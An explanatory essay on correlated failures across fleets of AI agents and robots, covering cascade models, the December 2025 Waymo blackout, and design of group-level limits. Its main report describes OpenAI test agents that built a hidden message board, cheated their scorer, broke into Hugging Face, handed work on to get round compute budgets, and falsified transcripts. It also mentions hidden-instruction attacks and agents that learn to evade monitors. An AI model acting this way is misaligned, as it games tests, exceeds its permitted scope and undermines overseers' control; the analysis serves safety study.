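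The compromise reaches about 31% of the fleet at *R* = 1.2 and 80% at *R* = 2. Dividing the fleet into 16 segments with no links between them reduces the 80% to 5%, because the compromise can't leave the segment where it began. An attacker who can start in all 16 segments at once still reaches 80% of the fleet.

The network has no hubs, each link carries the compromise independently of the others, and nobody disconnects or repairs an agent while the cascade spreads. Real fleets often have hubs, such as a file that hundreds of agents read and write. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but at a different value.

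The third result is about harm that nobody can undo, such as an agent deleting a company's only copy of its records. Suppose every agent in the fleet has a 50% chance of doing this during a shock and a 1% chance otherwise. With the same shock as before, the average in the worst 5% of periods is 0.01 + 0.49 × 3/5 = 0.304 deletions per agent. Shielding half of the agents from the shock, so that they delete only at the 1% rate, lowers this average to 0.157, but reviewing deletions afterwards leaves it at 0.304. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only preventing the action, or exposing fewer agents to the shared cause, reduces this kind of harm.

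The model assumes that detection does not help, since it places every check after the irreversible action. It also does not represent time. In practice, agents rarely all act in the same second. If an operator sees five agents delete records and switches off the other 995 in time, detection has prevented most of the harm. Nagaraj and Lee allow for a version of this, since they count releasing an update to a few agents first as a way to expose fewer of them.

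In the last group of results, agents respond to each other. Each agent adds to its own harm a fraction *λ* of the average harm among the others, for instance because it copies their trades. This multiplies the fleet's average by 1/(1 − *λ*), the same form as the total of a cascade. At *λ* = 0.6, the 0.75 from the first example becomes 1.875. Without a shock, copying raises the average but does not make a large fleet's worst periods much worse than its typical ones.

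The result changes if agents copy each other more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model, and *λ* is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm per agent is then 0.17 overall but 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods, even in a very large fleet. Using different models does not remove this difference. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as correlation without a common shock, although stress that reaches every agent at once is a shared cause in the everyday sense.

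No experiment has yet tested whether AI agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that they do a conjecture. In a related experiment they describe, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task that finance professionals had done before. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. So how much agents copy each other depends partly on the operator's instructions.

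A hacked agent can also spread a compromise by persuasion, by asking other agents to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee add the branching ratio for persuasion to the one for hacking. If hacking contributes 0.8 and persuasion 0.4, the sum is 1.2, and a fleet that looked safe when only hacking was counted can lose 31% of its agents. Adding the ratios is valid only if a persuaded agent can pass on the hack as well as the request. If it can pass on only the request, the larger ratio determines whether the cascade keeps spreading, and at 0.8 it dies out.

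Common shocks, cascades and copying all produce many failures at once, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by counting incidents. The investigator needs a record of what happened to individual systems and in what order. Part of that record is public for one large robotaxi failure.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a human employee, to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

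According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, some lights were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

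The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). An inspector who tested one car at one of them would probably have seen it stop, perhaps wait a few seconds for an assistant, and drive on correctly.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. Waymo reports that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that people had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, so not all of them were at dark lights. Some cars also stopped more than once. The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

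Even a few blocked roads held up emergency services. According to the SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

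A calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a queue can form. Suppose 12 assistants each answer one request a minute, or 720 an hour in total. On an ordinary day, 800 cars send an average of 600 requests an hour. If the cars need help independently of each other, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 25 and would exceed 720 only about once a century, so 12 assistants would seem to be enough.

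In a blackout, every car has the same reason to ask. Suppose 6,000 requests an hour now arrive. The backlog grows by

6,000 − 720 = 5,280 requests per hour,

or 88 a minute. After one minute, a car that asks for help waits about 7 minutes. After five minutes, 440 cars are ahead of it and the wait is about 37 minutes.

The queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each of the 800 cars needs help once every eight minutes of driving, about 700 will be stopped at a time. Hiring 12 more assistants would still leave about 600 stopped. But if the cars could handle nine out of ten dark junctions without help, requests would fall back to 600 an hour and the original 12 assistants could keep up.

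The actual blackout was far milder for Waymo than this example. According to Waymo (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, or one for every 43. That figure dates from after the blackout and doesn't show how many assistants were free to answer questions from San Francisco that night.

### What caused the backlog, and what Waymo changed

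Waymo attributes the backlog to cautious confirmation checks that it introduced early in its deployment and had not adjusted as it grew. The checks had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, puts more emphasis on the company's decisions. He told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble.

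At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives gave two reasons for not canceling trips at once during the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Finishing the trip is sensible for each passenger, but a car that keeps driving through a blackout may also send more requests to a queue that is already too long.

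Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, offered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless connection, that the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

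Waymo's filing makes the first two explanations less likely as the main cause, because requests were reaching the assistants and nearly all the cars eventually drove on. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo had too few assistants or managed the queue badly. The company later told the hearing that it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that sorting them was at least part of the trouble. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

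Waymo supplied the counts of dark signals crossed, cars in the area and stops. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* that the company at first refused to give the regulator the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. It released the number of stops three weeks later.

Smith has also long argued that the engineering standard for automated vehicles should set a minimum for the safe state that a car must reach when it cannot continue. Under a strict version, a car would have to leave the traffic lane before waiting for advice. This per-system requirement would have reduced the harm even with the same queue, but it would work less well where several robotaxis crowd one junction and have no free kerb to pull up to.

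After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can react sooner. It can now also tell cars that their whole region is blacked out, and they then ask for help less often. In the invented example, reducing requests works much better than doubling the staff. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. She and Koopman also favour extra permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal.

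These changes deal with blackouts, but other causes can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its service in San Francisco after several cars blocked junctions on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*, 2026). Koopman's example is an earthquake, which could stop the cars and damage the roads at the same time.

### Shared software spreads repairs as well as flaws

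Farmers who plant a single crop variety can lose the whole field to one disease. By analogy, writers on AI use the term monoculture for many systems that depend on one model. Their failures are highly correlated. But when a fleet of cars shares a model, the operator can also learn from one car's mistake and correct all the others, which makes every car less likely to fail.

A blackout is unlikely to stop hundreds of human drivers at junctions in this way, because they don't all wait for answers from the same office. But they also can't all learn from one driver's crash. At the March hearing, Waymo claimed that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If that figure is right, splitting the fleet among several less tested programs could cause more deaths on ordinary days than it prevented on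 exceptional ones.

A repair spreads fast only once engineers have written it, and an incomplete repair can still reach every car. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic, days after regulators restricted it from California's freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a software update handles the recall, so the cars can stay in service. An earlier recall, in May, covered nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another of its cars later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget.

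Operators can limit this risk by installing an update on a few systems first and watching them. If the update is bad, it harms only those few. But if it fixes a dangerous flaw, the rest of the fleet keeps that flaw until the trial ends, so an urgent repair needs a shorter trial than a new feature, which can wait weeks.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many agents depend on any single foundation model. How much this helps depends on whether different models fail independently. Take the fleet of 1,000 units again, with one failure a day on average and a correlation of 0.1 between units that run the same model. Suppose the operator divides the fleet equally among several models that are each as reliable as the first:

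| Models in the fleet | Standard deviation if different models fail independently | Standard deviation if their failures have a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

Using ten models instead of one reduces the spread in daily failures by two thirds if the models are independent, but by only a quarter if the correlation between models is half as strong as the correlation within one. Using more models may also raise the average number of failures. If a second model fails three times as often as the first, a fleet split evenly between them has two failures a day, where the first model alone would have one.

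Models from different developers may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same human writing. In their trading experiment, Hansen and Lee coloured good news red and bad news green, while still stating the probabilities in full. About a quarter of the models' decisions became outright errors. They attribute the errors to a human colour convention that the models had absorbed, and another model could learn the same convention from similar text.

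How much model diversity helps also depends on the type of failure. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a technical attack written for one model often fails against another, so a mix of models should slow its spread. A misleading request targets the task, and they see no reason it would work on only one model. They do not measure either effect. Their theorem about agents that copy each other under stress also shows that even fully different models can fail together.

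An operator can test a pair of models by giving both the same tasks and counting the tasks on which both fail. If each model fails once in 1,000 tasks, then 100,000 tasks should produce about ten joint failures if the models' failures have a correlation of 0.1, but probably none if they are independent. The result holds only for the kinds of task in the test. Testing two driving programs on ordinary street scenes, for example, would reveal little about how they behave in a blackout.

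## What did two large groups of AI agents do in 2026?

The simulated fisheries had five agents each. In 2026, two much larger groups of language-model agents worked together on real software. The first formed in July among agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had meant to keep apart, and it ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The second was part of a planned experiment in November, in which Hugging Face had agents jointly write a chatbot.

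### An evaluation that turned into an attack

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of tests of its agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof, which an automated scorer would judge. The company launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

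Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the test's developers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could break into the program through the weakness that the task named. Agents with these tasks started to look for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents while looking.

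That evening one agent left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had found this improvised message board and posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent each other over 70,000 messages and files.

At first the agents mostly asked questions, and some helped each other look for the intended solutions. By 10 July, most messages were about tricking the scorer into passing an impossible task. In one of these projects, the agents targeted Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs of the same test. On 11 July they broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, and by that afternoon roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

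The agents developed a structure that nobody had given them. The agent that founded the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a newer agent that had more left, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. The agents also adopted conventions for claiming a shared tool or telling others to stop using it, but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

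Even while the successor was active, it sent only about 10% of all assignments, and a different agent became an important coordinator of the attack. The successor was therefore far from being in command. If OpenAI had found and stopped only the successor, most of the delegation could have continued.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Both mechanisms from the previous section seem to have operated. The impossible tasks were a common cause, since they gave many agents the same reason to cheat at the same time. The board linked the agents, so one agent's discovery could spread to the others. When an agent reproduced an early success against Hugging Face and posted the result, hundreds dropped their other projects and joined in.

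### Who joined, and why

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board. This percentage understates how readily the agents joined, because many of them were not active on the board as the attack grew. Of the 533 that were, over 90% quickly took part.

A few of the 533 agents declined to join. At most 53 did not join quickly, and some of those may have run out of time. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, counts at least 20 agents that explicitly asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. It quotes three that considered warning a human, and reports that METR found no evidence that any agent tried to do so.

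The agents that joined the attack had generally recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents joined anyway because they expected the board's research to be useful to many agents, and because they tended to help those they saw as peers.

Accounts differ on what the group wanted from Hugging Face. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, describes the agents as searching for the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation fits better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its result. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so hundreds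 of agents may have worked for days on a problem that did not exist.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But the sacrifice was often small. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that the recipient of its message would lose nothing because it was already disqualified. An agent that cared only slightly about the others could have accepted.

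These conclusions about motive rest on what the agents wrote in messages and in their private reasoning. The Contraptions commentary *walter mitty effects in ai incident* points out that a stated reason can be a necessary part of how an agent works and still be a false account of why it acts. An agent may write about obeying the "collective" because it has adopted the board's way of talking. It is safer to conclude that agents reading the board during the attack nearly always joined it, whatever their motive.

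### What six days on the premises could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only the first, at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about how the company had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received over 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and about 1,300 transcripts that each recorded one agent's actions and reasoning.

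The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but in practice mostly the last week. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the cuts hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. They also acknowledge that their editing was influenced by a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

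David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, complains that OpenAI gave the investigators only limited access to its systems, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. The investigators praise the company for sharing so many transcripts during a busy period. Both views can be right, because the investigators had a lot of data but depended on OpenAI to select and supply it.

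The three investigators could not read that much text, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no case of it lying about the transcripts, but were not confident that they would have caught it. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, including some on other message boards.

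These limits affect some findings more than others. The volume of messages comes from a copy of the board itself, and an error of a few percent would not change the conclusions. The share of messages on each subject is less precise because it depends on automated sorting. The findings about motives are the least certain because they depend on both an AI's summary of the transcripts and an interpretation of what the agents wrote. Since Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, the report does not show why the others didn't use it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6% of them. The rest may have had solvable tasks, failed to find the board, or found it and left without using it.

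### Isolation describes the group

OpenAI's plan to keep the agents apart was a relational constraint, because it required that no agent be able to affect or inform any other. Testing one agent alone can't confirm this, because there is no other agent to contact. The tester has to run several at once and check whether anything passes between them.

Even a test with several agents can miss a problem that appears in a large group. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A trial with 100 agents would then reveal the problem only about 1% of the time. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is

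1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

The other agents don't need to be as inventive as the first, because they only have to find what it left behind. In July, agents set up another board about five hours before the main one, so deleting any one board would not have restored the isolation.

A group of 20,000 agents has about 200 million pairs, too many for anyone to test separately. The agents in the July tests depended on some of the same company infrastructure, and any shared channel counts as a link, so they were a multi-agent system before any of them sent a message. Operators have far less to examine if they list what their agents share instead of listing every pair.

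However, many of these agents were already trying to cheat before they met, so the incident was not another case of safe systems forming an unsafe group. If every agent had stayed within its task, the board would have been harmless, and a defender of per-system rules could fairly say that OpenAI should have fixed the individual agents first. Newsbeast reports that, according to OpenAI, agents also cheated in tests unrelated to hacking, including one about a protein database and one about a spreadsheet. The group made this fault much more harmful, because agents could combine partial results and newcomers had a project to join. Working isolation would have limited that harm, but it would not have made the agents more honest.

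### A limit the agent can't change

The agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but very few of them held back because of it. The attack lost momentum on 12 July, after many agents had stopped running, including all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. The search had also produced little of use. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped running at that point.

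The computing budget was an external limit, so unlike an instruction, it did not depend on an agent's willingness to follow it. The agent that founded the board could not extend its own budget, but it could give its work to an agent with a larger one. The budget therefore limited the founder but not the project, which continued under the successor. To limit the project, OpenAI would have needed to cap the agents' total computing use or find a way to stop them from passing work on.

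Both kinds of rule appear in a coding agent that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released as a research prototype in the autumn of 2026. Help Net Security's *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (2026) explains that the host, the program that runs the agent, enforces the lists of who may request work. A message in the team's chat can't widen the agent's permissions, however persuasive it is. By default, the agent also leaves it to people to merge finished changes into the shared code, but this rule is written in a prompt, and the host adds no merge controls of its own. A team that relies on this default is therefore trusting the agent to follow its instructions.

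An external limit restricts only what its designer thought of. For example, the host can reject a request from a stranger, but it can't detect when a permitted user asks for something foolish. An instruction such as "stay within your task" covers cases that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the agent's judgement and willingness to follow it. The two therefore complement each other.

### A planned group and its reviewers

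Hugging Face's chatbot experiment ran from 5 to 13 November 2026. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages, and the project accepted over 8,500 changes, or about one for every 20 messages. This planned group wrote about 19,000 messages a day, compared with roughly 14,000 messages and files a day on the board in July. These totals measure activity, and a high count of changes could equally come from steady progress or from agents repeatedly correcting each other.

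During the experiment, the agents came to approve each other's work. In ordinary software projects, separation of duties requires someone other than the author to review a change before it becomes part of the shared code. Agents that review each other satisfy the literal rule, but whether they satisfy its purpose depends on how independent the reviewer is.

As an invented example, suppose agents submit 8,500 changes, and 170 of them contain a serious mistake that the author overlooked. A reviewer that misses one in ten of these mistakes, independently of the author, lets 17 through. If the reviewer runs on the same model and tends to overlook the same things as the author, it might miss six in ten and let 102 through. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind might help very little, because the remaining mistakes are the ones the model tends to miss. The names on an approval are therefore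 weak evidence that a review was effective, since in both cases the record would show that a different agent had approved every change.

A reviewer can also lack independence because it wants the author to succeed. In July, agents helped other agents with a project they recognised as wrong, partly because they saw those agents as peers. A reviewer with that tendency might notice a mistake and approve the change anyway. Using a different model for the reviewer would not necessarily prevent this, since agents on at least two models took part in the July attack. The reviewer may also need a separate task and no contact with the author.

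Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine a group that had included that model. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the agents that assisted him, but he doubts this will hold for future models, according to Mother Jones.

Software projects that plan their teams of agents often keep a person at the last step. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes open-source projects in which agents sort incoming proposals, reproduce faults, write and review a fix, and then hand the result to a human to merge. One of these projects, Vercel's AI SDK, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 proposed changes waiting by late June. At the pace of the November experiment, a person would have had to approve a change every minute and a half, day and night. They could keep up only by approving most changes unread, which would make their approval as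 empty as a copied agent's. To keep the human check meaningful, a project must slow the agents down or send people only a selection of the changes.

### How far two cases generalise

Neither group was typical of how organisations used agents in 2026. Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents in the middle of the year, except in coding software, and the November experiment falls within that exception. Such connections may be rare partly because they are technically difficult. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from later in November, calls multi-agent systems "hard to get working", because each added agent changes the context and budget of the others. If this difficulty is part of the reason, deliberate connections may quickly become common once better tools exist.

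The finding is less reassuring about accidental connections. Before the July tests, OpenAI would have belonged to the majority that Reid and colleagues describe, because it ran very many agents and intended no links among them. A survey of intended links would have recorded tens of thousands of separate agents. Any firm whose agents share storage or internal services could be in the same position on a smaller scale, although most firms do not run thousands of agents on similar tasks at once.

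Several unusual conditions also made the July incident more likely. The agents were assigned to hack, and some had a task they could not complete honestly. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, and it attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). An ordinary customer-service agent has neither the same abilities nor the same reason to look for a way around its task.

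Parts of the behaviour seem to occur elsewhere. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI agents. It also describes a group of agents that Google DeepMind built to solve mathematical problems, in which some agents began to cheat and others began to counter the cheating. These cases make it harder to dismiss the July events as a freak accident, but they also come from leading AI laboratories with powerful models and large numbers of agents.

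A single case is enough to show that something is possible, and these two groups show that agents meant to be separate can find each other and organise, and that agents given a shared project can end up reviewing their own kind. Estimating how often this happens would require a count of the occasions when many agents shared infrastructure and nothing went wrong, but people rarely investigate those.

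## How is a group-level constraint designed?

If 50 agents share a database that can answer 2,000 requests a second, their total requests must stay within that limit, but no agent can ensure this on its own. A designer has to turn the limit into rules that each agent can follow with the information it has. The same task arises when two robots must stay apart, when a firm updates a whole fleet, and when nobody owns all the agents involved.

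### Dividing a total

There are several ways to keep the 50 agents within 2,000 requests a second:

| Method | Requests per second with ten agents active | Can the total exceed 2,000? | Shared point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 400 | No | None |
| Central allocator | Up to 2,000 | Only if old grants outlast a crash | The allocator |
| Tradable permits | Up to 2,000, once idle agents have sold theirs | Only if someone copies a permit | The record of who holds permits |
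| Local adjustment | About 1,365 on average | Yes, when many agents start at once | The signal from the database |

Under an equal split, each agent may send 40 requests a second whatever the others do, so the agents don't need to communicate. But when only ten of them have work, they can send only 10 × 40 = 400 requests a second, and the remaining 1,600 go unused even if those ten have long queues.

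A central allocator is a program that collects the agents' demands and grants shares that add up to no more than 2,000. It can give ten active agents 200 each. If it then crashes, and the other 40 agents get work and fall back on the equal split of 40 each, the total could reach 10 × 200 + 40 × 40 = 3,600. To prevent this, the designer can make every grant expire after a few seconds and have the agents wait that long before they fall back.

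A hybrid design avoids the wait by guaranteeing each agent 20 requests a second and having the allocator distribute the other 1,000. Ten active agents can then send 120 each. If the allocator crashes, every agent still has its 20.

With tradable permits, the designer issues 2,000 permits, each allowing one request a second, and idle agents sell theirs to busy ones. This suits agents with different owners, because nobody has to judge whose work matters most. However, trading takes time, and an owner might hoard permits to hold back a rival. An urgent job with a small budget may also go without permits.

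Under local adjustment, each active agent slowly raises its own request rate and cuts it when the database signals that it is busy. Suppose each agent raises its rate by one request per second each second, and halves it when signaled that the total has passed 1,800. If the signal takes two seconds to arrive, 50 agents add another 100 requests per second before they respond, so the total peaks at 1,900, falls to 950 and climbs again. If the signal were set at 2,000 instead, the total would pass the limit in every cycle. The lower setting can still fail if 40 idle agents start simultaneously at ten requests per second each, because they add 400 to the total.

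Local adjustment may be good enough to protect a database, which can usually survive a second of overload. It would be a poor way to enforce a drone operator's cap of 25 aircraft, because a twenty-sixth drone breaches the cap even if it lands a minute later.

For an outcome constraint, the designer must first convert the state of the environment into an amount that the agents may use. Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 megalitres above its minimum level, another 40 flow in each day, and a drought may last 100 days. The agents can draw 40 + 1,000/100 = 50 megalitres a day between them. If only 15 flow in each day, the allowance falls to 25. The operator has to recalculate the allowance as the weather changes and then divide it among the agents using one of the same methods.

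### Keeping two robots apart

Separation depends on where both robots are at every moment, so a designer can't hand out fixed shares of it in advance. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describe a widely used solution, the control barrier function. It starts from a measure of how safe the pair is:

*h* = *d*² − *D*²,

where *d* is the distance between the robots and *D* is the smallest distance the designer allows. The robots are far enough apart as long as *h* is zero or more.

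The designer then limits how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. When the robots are far apart, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is never less than *h*₀ × e^(−*αt*) after a time *t*, so it can't become negative.

For two robots driving straight at each other, *h* falls at a rate of 2*d* times their closing speed. The condition therefore limits the closing speed to *α*(*d*² − *D*²)/(2*d*). With a minimum distance of 1 metre and *α* equal to 1 per second, the limits are:

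| Distance apart | Highest closing speed | Each robot's half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The last column divides the duty between the robots. If each robot limits its own approach to half of the permitted speed, the sum stays within the limit, and each needs to know only the other's position, not its speed or destination. As with the equal split of requests, this leaves some of the allowance unused. If one robot is parked 5 metres away, the other may approach at only 1.2 metres a second, although 2.4 would be safe. The shares could be unequal, for example to let a robot with an urgent delivery go faster, as long as they add up to the permitted speed.

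In a larger group, each robot has one such limit for every other robot. Its controller chooses the permitted velocity closest to the one that would take the robot to its goal.

The robots in this calculation can change speed instantly. A real robot travelling at 2 metres a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so the designer has to add stopping distance to the margin. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), which deals with robots with different abilities, adds that the limits for different pairs can conflict in a crowd. A robot may then have no command that satisfies all of them.

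### Safe but stuck

In the controller that Grover and colleagues describe, separation is a strict requirement, while reaching the goal is only a preference. Robots that stand still forever satisfy the separation requirement, even if they never reach the goal.

Suppose two robots meet in an open hall, and each is heading for a point directly behind the other. Each controller's preferred velocity points straight at the other robot. The closest permitted velocity has the same direction but a lower speed. Both robots therefore slow down until they face each other at the minimum distance, even though there is room to go around. Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens when the robots and their goals lie on one line in this way. Making one robot head for its goal more aggressively than the other doesn't prevent it. In a laboratory test, three real robots also got stuck, and a person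 had to free them.

A small sideways push can separate the robots, but they may get stuck again, so researchers have looked for more reliable methods. Grover and colleagues developed a procedure that lets robots leave a deadlock without central control, and tested it on small groups. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), each robot switches on such a procedure only when it needs it. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) instead prevents deadlocks at doorways and junctions by having each robot slightly change its motion in advance.

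When warehouse robots' paths cross in narrow corridors, the robots can't move aside, so one has to wait. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) allow at most one robot at a time into a zone around the crossing. A central controller collects every robot's position and speed and calculates all their accelerations together. The designer supplies a table of numbers that makes the controller favour solutions in which, for example, robot A slows down for robot B, but this preference doesn't fix the order in which the robots cross.

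Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions under which the robots can't deadlock, but the robots then need a larger safety margin than separation alone would require, and they all depend on one controller. The evidence so far comes from simulations, in which the robots also coped when one of them broke down.

A designer who wants progress as well as safety has to require progress explicitly, for example by setting a deadline for every robot to clear the crossing. Someone must also decide what happens when a robot can't meet both requirements. Usually, separation takes priority over the deadline and the robot asks a person for help, which is acceptable only if enough people are available.

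### Limits on communication and variety of models

Restricting which agents can communicate with each other defends against cascades. Suppose each agent has links to eight others, and a compromise crosses each link with probability 0.2. The branching ratio is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and under the random-network model described earlier, one hacked agent can cause the loss of 64% of a large fleet. With four links per agent, the ratio is 0.8 and the expected loss is five agents.

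A designer can also restrict what passes through a link. Reid and colleagues recommend lists of approved, monitored channels, and fixed forms instead of free text. An insurance agent, for instance, would pass on a claim number, a date and an amount rather than a paragraph describing the claim. A form leaves less room for misunderstandings and hidden instructions, and gives the operator a convenient place to check and log what agents exchange. Reid and colleagues cite a study that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

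These restrictions slow the agents down and can block a useful question that nobody anticipated. They also have little effect on agents that coordinate by watching prices. If an operator trains agents to avoid whatever its monitors detect, the agents may learn to communicate in ways that the monitors miss.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) applies the same idea to permissions. One agent should not have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at the same time, because text on a web page could induce it to send the data to an attacker. Dividing these permissions among several narrow agents blocks this attack. It also adds coordination work, which the paper acknowledges can outweigh the savings from using specialised agents. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, are also difficult to divide.

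Using a variety of models can guard against common-cause failures, but different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues report a comparison of over 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

Using a variety of models is also a weak defence against a false belief that has already entered a shared file. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Recording who created each file, and on what evidence, would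 have addressed the cause more directly than adding another model.

### Releasing an update in stages

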